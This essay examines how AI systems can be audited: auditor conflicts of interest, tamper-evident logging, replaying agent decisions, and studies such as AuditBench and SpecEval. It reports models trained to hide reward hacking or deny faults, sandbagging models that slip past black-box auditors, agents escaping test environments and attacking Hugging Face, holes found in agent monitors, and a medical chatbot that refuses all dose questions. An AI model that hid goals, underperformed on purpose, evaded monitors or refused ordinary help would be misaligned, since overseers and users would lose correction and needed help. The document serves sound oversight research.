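An auditor who depends on officials for work would want to please them. A state that feared losing AI companies might favour lenient auditors, while a governor in a public dispute with a company might favour hostile ones. Drawing the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms would mostly solve this problem, as long as officials couldn't manipulate the list.

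The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth. Suppose a state has five suitable firms, but two have advised the developer on its safety plan and a third has no expertise in biology. That leaves two firms in the draw, and the developer can probably guess which one it will get next year.

The necessary skills also vary widely. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues call for experts in areas including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. A single random draw might assign a cybersecurity firm to judge how a chatbot talks to depressed teenagers. The state could run a separate draw for each speciality, but that would leave even fewer firms in each pool.

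### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have access similar to that of the developer's staff, and they usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such evaluators can find problems that no outside test would reveal, because many risks depend on how a company uses and monitors AI internally. For example, an outsider who can only send questions to a finished model can't see whether anyone reads the alerts when an AI agent tries to escape its test environment.

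METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. That is a lot for one person to find, but the assessment covered a narrow part of one company.

The second assessment showed how much an audit depends on the terms auditors work under. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days investigating on site. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Companies could redact sensitive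 information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing.

Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers every day may start to think like them. They may also hope for a job at the company, which can pay far more than a nonprofit. Charnock and colleagues discuss waiting periods in evaluators' contracts, though mainly to protect trade secrets. They also propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if other channels fail. Rotating the evaluators would help too, but it would remove people who had just learned how the systems work.

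Embedding evaluators at developers suits conformance audits better than value audits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports it as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Kalkar and colleagues worry that it encourages a narrow, developer-centred view of evaluation. They argue that a finding should apply only to one version of a system in one use, because the same model may screen job applicants in one place and draft emails in another. An evaluator at the language model's developer wouldn't meet the father with the feverish child, or the clinician who took two days to call him back.

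### Public inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on the company for fees and have no contract that it could cancel. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An inspector with legal powers could demand the records that the investigators at OpenAI couldn't obtain.

Inspectors also have conflicts of interest. They may want a later job in the industry, and their superiors may have political reasons to find fault or overlook it. Official standards can change quickly, as the federal government's revisions to its contract terms on "unbiased" AI show. Civil servants with secure jobs and published methods could resist some of this pressure, especially if courts could review their decisions.

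A lack of expertise is probably the biggest obstacle, because the people best able to test a frontier model can earn several times a government salary in industry. Governments can hire outside experts for particular tests, as the European Commission is allowed to do, but they still need staff who can tell whether the experts did good work. Governments also need the will to use their powers. New York City requires audits of hiring software but has enforced the law weakly, which shows the risk of passing an audit law without an active inspectorate.

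Public inspectors would face a further conflict in a value audit if the state had written the rule under examination, because they would be judging their own employer's work. AB 1405 forbids private auditors to evaluate their own work, and the same principle suggests that whoever sets a standard shouldn't audit whether it reflects public values. A public body could audit a company's own rules, but an independent organisation or a body that answers to the legislature would be better for auditing the state's rules.

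### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a more radical division of the work. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these bodies, which would compete for clients. Unlike auditors, private regulators would write detailed rules as well as check compliance.

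For medical chatbots, the government might set a maximum number of harmful dosing errors per million conversations. One private regulator might require its clients' chatbots to refuse every question about doses, while another might let them read out the packet leaflet after asking for a child's weight. The health service's chatbot supplier could choose either regulator, and the government would withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients exceeded the limit.

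With private regulators, officials wouldn't need to understand every technical method, and the regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and better ones. But developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, just as bond sellers chose the rating agency that would rate them most favorably. To address this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government supervise the regulators and hold them to its targets.

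This answer works for common harms, which officials can count, but much less well for rare disasters. Suppose one regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a laxer regulator's clients had a 2% chance. After ten years, there would be about a 74% chance that neither group had caused one, in which case the two regulators would look equally good. The government would have to judge their methods instead, which would take the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

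California considered a similar arrangement in the first version of SB 813, which would have let the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI systems under their own plans for keeping risk acceptable. The final law gives designated organisations no power to certify or ban a system. Under the November report's proposal, licensed organisations would turn standards into tests, but the state would set the baseline standards. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

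The idea also gives public values a definite role in the government's choice of outcomes. But if the only target were for dosing errors, a chatbot could meet it by refusing every question. Officials would need a second target for how often the chatbot should help, and to set it, somebody would first have to find out how many refusals patients would accept to avoid one wrong dose.

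## How a log can be made trustworthy, and what can be learned from it

An auditor can rely on a log only if it contains the right details and nobody has secretly changed them. Cryptography can reveal changes but can't recover details the software never recorded, so the first step is to choose which fields to log.

### One entry in the chatbot's log

Suppose the father with the feverish child writes to the health service's chatbot at two in the morning. A useful log entry might look like this:

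| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2027, 02:14:07 | When did this happen, and what came before it? |
| Model version | Supplier's release of 12 January | Which software wrote the reply? |
| Specification version | Version 12 | Which rules were in force? |
| Input | "My two-year-old has a fever. How much paracetamol can I give her?" | What did the user ask? |
| Output | "I can't state doses. A clinician will call you." | What did the chatbot tell him? |
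| Tools called | Callback system, request 5521 | What did the software do besides reply? |
| Rule triggered | Dose rule, score 0.91, threshold 0.75 | Why did it refuse, and was it a close call? |
| Human action | None yet | Did a person step in? |

The entry also needs a serial number and a code for the conversation. When the clinician phones two days later, the software should record the call in a new entry with the same conversation code, because filling in the blank in the old entry would look the same as tampering.

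The specification version may be the most useful field for a value audit. If the service rewrites the dose rule between versions 12 and 13, an auditor can compare how often parents repeat a refused question under each version.

The score and threshold matter because many logs contain enough to repeat a decision but too little to judge it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) makes this argument with the example of a fraud model that gives a payment a score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 that triggers a review. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs both numbers to ask whether the model misjudged it or somebody set the threshold too high. Similarly, a parent's question to the chatbot about whether it is fine to double the amount on the packet might score 0.72 and get an answer. If the log entry contained only "no rule triggered", the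 auditor would have to guess what went wrong.

Solozobov developed his framework by analysis and hasn't tested it on live systems, but the need to record thresholds doesn't depend on the rest of the framework.

### Hashes, chains and trees

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that logs are ordinary computer files, so anyone with enough access can rewrite them to describe events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide their activity. Many organisations send their logs to a separate, restricted computer, but whoever runs that computer could still alter them.

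A hash function makes alterations detectable. It turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who kept the hash of the father's entry could hash the entry again a year later. If the two hashes differed, the entry must have changed.

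A hash chain lets the auditor check a whole log with one hash:

1. The software hashes entry 1.
2. It joins that hash to the text of entry 2 and hashes the two together.
3. It joins the result to the text of entry 3 and hashes again, and so on.

Each hash is computed as hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is the hash function, eₙ is the latest entry and hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone edits entry 1, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. Deleting an entry or swapping two also changes the later hashes.

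The chain isn't enough on its own, because someone who controls the whole log can edit entry 1 and then recalculate every hash after it. For a million short entries, this might take a computer a few seconds. The service therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. If someone then edited the log, its final hash wouldn't match the regulator's copy. The regulator learns nothing about the patients, because nobody can work back from the hash to their conversations.

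A service can rewrite any entries made since it last lodged a hash, so one that lodges a hash every midnight can rewrite at most a day's entries, while one that does so once a year could rewrite months of them. A dishonest service could also keep two versions of its log and lodge a different hash with each of two outsiders, so the outsiders need to compare the hashes they receive.

To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, a checker has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into a single "root", which the service deposits with the outsider.

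If entry 3 is the father's conversation, he can check that it is in the log as follows:

1. He hashes his own copy of the conversation.
2. The service gives him the hash of entry 4, and he combines the two.
3. The service gives him the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and he adds that.
4. The service gives him the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and he adds that.
5. He compares the result with the root that the outsider holds.

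The service had to supply only three hashes and didn't have to show him anyone else's conversation. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of eight (2³) entries takes three hashes, and a log of about a million (2²⁰) takes 20. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, less than a short email.

Someone might be able to work out what a short entry says by hashing guesses until one matches. Software can prevent this by adding a long random number to every entry before hashing it. A service that has to delete old conversations for privacy reasons can keep their hashes so that the rest of the tree can still be checked, but an auditor couldn't learn from the hashes alone what the deleted conversations contained.

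### Events that never reach the log

None of this proves that the software logged every event. If the chatbot states a dose and the software writes no entry, every hash will still match. The service could also write a false entry, and the chain would preserve it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the tampering it would reveal:

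| Grade | Evidence | Tampering it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the AI system |
| 2 | Signed logs whose hashes an outsider holds | Also changes by the operator or provider after lodging the hash |
| 3 | Records from hardware that certifies which software ran | Also entries that the provider made up before lodging the hash |

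Even grade 3 fails if an attacker has compromised the hardware, and it shows which software ran but not whether that software behaved well.

A record can also get the top grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that applied their scale to its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a partial page is still valid, so checking it doesn't reveal that text is missing. Similarly, if the health service's software stored only the first 2,000 characters of each reply, the log would pass every check even if it omitted a dose in the last line.

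Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of whether the recording finished, what set of events it came from, and what the provider left out and why. The provider writes that statement, so an auditor still needs an independent count. The health service could number each message as it arrives, before any filter runs, so that a missing entry would leave a gap in the sequence. If the model's supplier charges for each request, its invoices would give another count. An auditor could also send messages to the chatbot and look for them in the log, as long as the service couldn't tell which messages came from the auditor.

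### Committing to a rule without revealing it

Some rules stop working once people can read them. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, fraudsters would avoid them. But an organisation that keeps its rule secret could apply a different one to each person. Kroll and colleagues propose that the organisation commit to its rule in advance without publishing it, as if sealing it in an envelope.

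Suppose a supermarket uses a secret formula to rank job applicants. Before applications open, it hashes the formula together with a long random number and publishes the hash. If an applicant later complains, the supermarket shows the formula and the random number to a judge, who hashes them and compares the result with the published hash. If the supermarket had changed the formula in the meantime, the two hashes wouldn't match.

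The supermarket may not even have to show the formula to a judge. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With one, the supermarket could prove to a rejected applicant that the committed formula, applied to her CV, had produced her score. Kroll described combining commitments and proofs in this way in a talk with the same title as the paper. These tools can guarantee that an organisation fixed its rule before it knew whom it would affect, and then used the same rule for everyone. Other methods in the paper stop the organisation from rigging random choices, and Kroll and colleagues apply them to the lottery for some US visas.

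Other researchers have designed similar systems for government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that these are consistent, without alerting the person under investigation. The paper reports that the cryptography runs efficiently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that the public could check and nobody could back-date, even if the records and the rules stayed secret.

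Such proofs are much easier to produce for a short formula than for a large language model. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, methods for proving what a frontier model computed aren't yet ready for everyday use. A commitment also doesn't show that the rule is fair. If the formula marked down everyone with a gap in their employment history, the supermarket could prove that it had applied the same formula to every carer it rejected. But commitments do give a value audit a reliable history of the rules. If the health service had committed to version 12 of its specification and a child then came to harm, it couldn't claim that it had been using version 13.

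### Why a replay may not explain a decision

Feeding a logged question back into the chatbot may not reproduce the mistake, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. If the chatbot states a dose in one of every 100 replies to the father's question, an investigator who asks it 100 times has about a 37% chance of seeing only refusals. Kroll and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that someone who controls a random process can rerun it until it gives the result they want.

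Turning down a model's randomness isn't enough to make its output repeatable. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times at a setting meant to remove the randomness. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). They then diverged because the model's calculations varied slightly with how busy the server was. With special software, the model produced the same text every time, but a change of hardware or software version can still alter the result.

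A replay also requires the original model, which the supplier may have withdrawn, and any outside information as it was that night. Some steps shouldn't be repeated. Rerunning the father's whole conversation would send the clinician a second callback request, so Mahale wants providers to label each tool as safe or unsafe to run again.

A decision that several AI agents made together is even harder to explain. One agent might look up medical guidance, another draft the reply and a third check it. Solozobov argues that the decision, the evidence and the responsibility become scattered in such systems. A log could list every step in the right order without showing which one caused a wrong answer.

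Mahale changes one step, reruns the steps that follow and measures how far the result moves. He shows how this can mislead with an invented chain of four steps, in which only a lookup and the final step affect the result. If the later steps make fresh random choices, changing the irrelevant first step appears to matter exactly as much as changing the lookup, because the rerun also redoes the lookup. Reusing the original random choices fixes this, and the irrelevant steps then score zero. But in about one run in ten, the final step happens to reverse what the lookup found. The lookup's two effects on the result then cancel out and it also scores zero, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence.

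Two reasonable methods can identify different steps as the cause. Jaineet Shah's method looks for the point at which the outcome became settled. In 60 runs of Mahale's chain, it picked the final step every time, while Mahale's method picked the lookup in 52 of them. An auditor who names "the cause" of a wrong dose should therefore explain which method she used and what it measures.

Mahale lists 12 requirements for a log that would make this kind of analysis possible, including a record of the order of the steps, the source of each random choice, the hardware and software, and any outside information the agents read. He argues that recording the source of the random choices takes no extra work if engineers plan for it, but that they can't add this record afterwards. Keeping such logs is fairly urgent in the EU because, he notes, people have had a right to an explanation of some high-risk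 decisions since August 2026, about sixteen months before the first logging duties begin.

Mahale tested his formulas only against hand calculations on artificial chains. He also designed an experiment to test whether the records companies normally keep point to the true cause of a decision, but he had no live system to run it on. No provider has tried to meet his 12 requirements. His examples prove that these methods can mislead, but it is unclear how often they or ordinary logs would mislead a real investigator.

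### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a log of this text may not show the real reason for a decision, because the answer may depend on something the text leaves out. For example, a chatbot might write that it is refusing to state a dose because the child is only two, when it would also have refused to state a dose for an adult. An auditor can test this by changing the age to thirty and asking again. If the chatbot still refuses, the child's age probably wasn't the deciding factor.

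The written reasoning may also be getting harder to use. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged a substantial decrease in "chain-of-thought monitorability", which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a similar statement from the model card and notes that it rests on OpenAI's own evaluations.

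Written reasoning may still have influenced the answers even if monitorability has decreased, and reasoning that is easy to follow may leave out the real cause of an answer. An auditor should therefore treat the reasoning as a source of ideas to test and rely more on the inputs, outputs and tool calls.

### What Anthropic learned from 308,210 conversations

One log entry may show why the chatbot refused one father, but to find out whether the rule serves parents badly in general, somebody has to study thousands of conversations without exposing patients' private details.

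In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used AI to read conversations and identify which values the company's Claude models expressed in ordinary use. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model removed those that mainly concerned facts, which left 308,210.

Claude models then read these conversations and gave the values in each short labels, such as "patient wellbeing", leaving out private details. The researchers counted something as a value if it appeared to guide a reply. For example, if a user complained that his job didn't match his role and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The system discarded labels that came from only one or a few conversations, then checked the rest again for private information. In a test, human reviewers found that the labels accurately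 represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

The study found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). How often others appeared depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

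This kind of study can help a conformance audit by revealing clusters of bad behaviour. A few rare but worrying labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its rules. The researchers reported these cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

For a value audit, the refusals may be more informative. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations and resisted them in only 5.4%, but it tended to state its own values more openly when it resisted or tried to change the user's perspective. The health service could analyze its chatbot's refusals in a similar way every few months to see whether more parents were objecting that they needed the information. The Anthropic study covered only one week, so it couldn't detect such a trend.

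Discarding rare labels protects privacy, but it could also hide a problem that affects only a small group, such as families of children with a rare liver disease. The results also don't show whether users agreed with the values Claude expressed, or what people who never use Claude would think of them.

### Why a developer's own study isn't an independent audit

Anthropic chose the sample, wrote the definitions, supplied the models that analyzed the conversations, and decided what to publish. It released the list of values and their frequencies, but outsiders can't check these against the conversations.

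Even a sensible filter can change what a study finds. This one removed about 392,000 conversations because they seemed mainly factual. A similar filter might classify "How much paracetamol can I give her?" as a factual question, and a study of the dose chatbot would then leave out the refusals an auditor most needs to see.

Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude might be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own replies because its training emphasised being helpful. They suggest that it might also understand those replies better than another model would. Both could be true, and an outsider could check by having another company's model label the same conversations.

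Ghanem and Al-Bander's full scale covers this problem. It grades the quality of the evidence, who controls the auditor, and how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit. Each grade runs from 0 to 3, and the lowest becomes the overall grade. *Values in the Wild* would probably get 1 for evidence and 0 for both control and shared technology, so 0 overall. It was published as research, though, and isn't presented as an audit.

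Some experimental evidence suggests that shared technology matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families made the same mistakes so often that they were equivalent to only about two independent judges. The equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges are equivalent to two if ρ is about 0.44. If ρ is 0.5, no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. However, the experiment tested how AI models evaluate text, so the result may not carry over to audits.

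The paper's figures come from a model rather than from measurements. In the model, a company's internal team audits an AI agent with another agent from the same model family, using logs that the provider controls. For two of the four kinds of fault, the team finds and reports 5.9% of what the first agent missed. It finds none of the other two kinds, altered logs and secret cooperation between the agents, because the logs contain no trustworthy evidence of them. The 5.9% depends on assumptions, including that the team reports 60% of the faults its agent catches. Other plausible assumptions give figures from 2.0% to 15.7%.

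The overall grade can also mislead. In the same model, an internal team with different technology and excellent evidence gets an overall grade of 1, but it performs better in the worst case (51.6%) than an outside firm that scores 2 on everything (45.8%). Publishing all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend, would show readers this kind of trade-off.

A developer could turn a study like Anthropic's into something closer to an audit without handing over its logs. It would lodge the root of its Merkle tree with a regulator. The auditor would then pick entry numbers at random, and the developer would have to produce those entries along with the hashes that connect them to the root. The developer couldn't swap an embarrassing conversation for a harmless one, because the replacement wouldn't match the root. A model from another company could label the conversations on the developer's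 computers, so that only the totals would leave those computers.

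## Experiments on whether audits find broken rules

An audit can fail to reveal a broken rule because the auditor checks too few records, hides a bad result, overlooks a concealed fault or trusts a judge that misreads the rule. Experiments and simple arithmetic give an idea of how serious each problem is.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from the health service's chatbot and finds no breach of the dose rule. The chatbot could still be breaking the rule in up to 0.1% of conversations, or up to 10,000 a year if it handles 10 million.

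This limit comes from the rule of thumb that, after n clean records, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n records are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So a chatbot that broke the rule in 0.1% of conversations would produce a clean sample of 3,000 about one time in twenty. To bring the limit down to 100 breaches a year, the auditor would need 300,000 clean records. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about three years.

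The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. If she notices only half of them, the limit doubles.

Random samples provide the least information about rare situations. If one conversation in 500 concerns a child's dose, a sample of 3,000 will contain about six of them. Six records are too few for the rule of thumb, but if all six are clean, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the breach rate in such conversations. A chatbot that stated a dose to one parent in three would have no breaches in six such conversations about 9% of the time.

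The auditor therefore also needs targeted tests, which try to make the chatbot break the rule. She could write 300 messages from worried parents, including some who claim to be writing a school quiz, and see whether the chatbot refuses them all. This would reveal far more about how it handles questions about children's doses than the random sample did. But she would still need the random sample to estimate how often the chatbot breaks the rule in ordinary use, because real parents may rarely write such messages.

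### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good sampling is useless if the auditor doesn't report what she finds. In the best experiment on this problem, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a new way to choose and pay auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, the plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements at most plants, so some auditors probably didn't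 take them all.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put half the plants in each region under a new system:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
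- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from using more honest people.

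The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for such plants and an honest report put them at the greatest risk.

The trial is strong evidence that incentives affect auditors' honesty, because the researchers assigned plants to groups at random and could compare each auditor's readings with independent ones. But they introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't separate the effect of randomly assigning auditors from the effects of the other changes. Other data from the trial suggest that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

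AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, since the Illinois law lets a developer choose and pay its auditor. The trial therefore supports proposals for the state to assign auditors. The trial's repeated measurements would be harder to copy, because two honest auditors might disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was manipulative, while two technicians who test the same chimney should get similar readings. Repeat tests would work better for counts, such as how many of 300 questions about doses a stored copy of the chatbot refuses.

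The small number of AI developers would also weaken random checks. If a team in Gujarat falsified reports on all 15 of its plants, and technicians had a 20% chance of rechecking each plant, the chance of at least one recheck would be about 96%. An AI audit firm that wrote one report a year would face only a 20% chance of a recheck that year. With so few companies, a regulator could afford to repeat part of every AI audit instead.

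### Looking for a hidden fault

Even an honest auditor can miss a fault that somebody has hidden. Researchers study this with "auditing games", in which one group trains a model to behave badly and others try to find out how, without knowing what to look for.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which they trained a model to have a hidden fault, the objective of "reward hacking", which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors with only "black-box" access, who could send inputs and read outputs but not look inside the model, couldn't reliably identify these models.

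Auditing games with human investigators are hard to repeat, because people who already know the fault can't search for it again. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator, so researchers can run the same audit many times.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 made-up documents that described it.

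The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model it was auditing. In most runs, it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

Three of the extra tools gave the investigator more control over the model's input. With "prefilling", the investigator wrote the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue. With "text completion", it gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. With "user sampling", it made the model write the user's next message. Each tool also had a batch version, in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all.

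| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

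"White-box" tools, which read or change a model's internal calculations, raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. Altering models to make them more honest may have hurt because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions.

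The investigator also used some tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it. When it had Petri's summaries, it asked the model fewer questions of its own. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

Some faults, though, were much easier to find with the right tool. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat alone. A tool called batch user sampling made the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue helped the investigator find the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A random sample of ordinary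 conversations might contain no such users.

The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group best resembles a future frontier model, so an auditor shouldn't promise a success rate based on the easiest group.

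These figures may overstate what auditors can do, because a client would have little use for a report with ten accusations and no indication of which was true. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour also tends to leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find. But a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, and human experts might too.

The main lesson for a law on audits is that auditors' access should include control over the model's input. The three batch tools count as black-box methods, but an ordinary chat window doesn't let a user remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply. An auditor with only a customer account therefore couldn't use the best tools in the experiment. She may also need white-box access to find some faults, but the results suggest that she would need time to learn how to use it.

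### Testing models against their developers' own rules

A conformance auditor has an easier job than the investigator in AuditBench because she can read the rules and test them one by one. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers this way, using 46 statements from OpenAI's published rules, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from Google's.

For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented situations that might lead a model to break it. Under one OpenAI statement, models should be "rationally optimistic", so a test might feature a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all. An AI judge then assessed whether each reply followed the statement.

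The main measure used the developer's own model as the judge, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules as that developer's model interprets them. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Averaging the scores of three judges from different companies gave similar results.

Google's score is the hardest to interpret because the rules came from a 2022 paper about a research chatbot called Sparrow, and Google may never have trained its later models to follow them. None of the scores measures how often a model breaks rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad replies.

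OpenAI has since published its own test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to cover the parts of the Model Spec, OpenAI's specification for its models, that concern text conversations. For each prompt, the AI judge received a short note explaining what would count as compliance. In one prompt, a model was told to reply only with a single haiku and a user then asked for three, so the model had to write just one to comply.

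| Model | Replies that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better, but OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models, which may explain part of the improvement. The fall from 89% to 87% amounts to about 12 prompts, so it may be due to chance. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because a trivial formatting error counts as much as dangerous advice. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations and don't include attempts to trick the model.

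Other studies have put models under more pressure. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) divides Anthropic's specification into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and tests models in hostile multi-turn conversations. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, wrote four prompts for each rule: a direct request, a request hidden in a scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to push the model to break the rule.

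Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the Model Spec's hard constraints that applied to it, whereas two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1%. In OpenAI's evaluation, Guo and Wolfe measured 72% compliance for GPT-4o. The two GPT-4o results may not conflict, because Guo and Wolfe counted replies, while Rhodes and Singer counted rules, and the prompts and selection of rules also differed. If a model gave a good reply 72% of the time, and its four replies to each rule were independent, all four would be good for only 27% of the rules, so counting every rule with at least one bad reply as a failure would give a failure rate of 73%. An audit report that gives a compliance percentage should explain what was counted.

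Prompts can test only some rules. Rhodes and Singer collected 1,003 obligations from 11 documents and asked three AI models which ones a chatbot could obey or break in a single action. By majority vote, the models selected 68% of the obligations in developers' specifications, but only about 32% of those in laws on AI transparency and 25% of those in rules on financial conduct. Most of the others apply to companies. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Only the provider can fulfil this duty, even though a chatbot can state that it is an AI. An auditor who used only prompts would therefore leave most of the legal obligations untested.

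Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules, including some of the most important, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the developers' usage policies prohibit. All but one of these rules came from the developers' own specifications. Outside auditors may therefore need a developer's permission to test, for example, whether its model will help with a nerve agent.

### Using disagreement to find bad rules

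A low score might mean that the model is faulty or that the rules are impossible to follow. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictory or vague rules by finding questions on which models disagreed.

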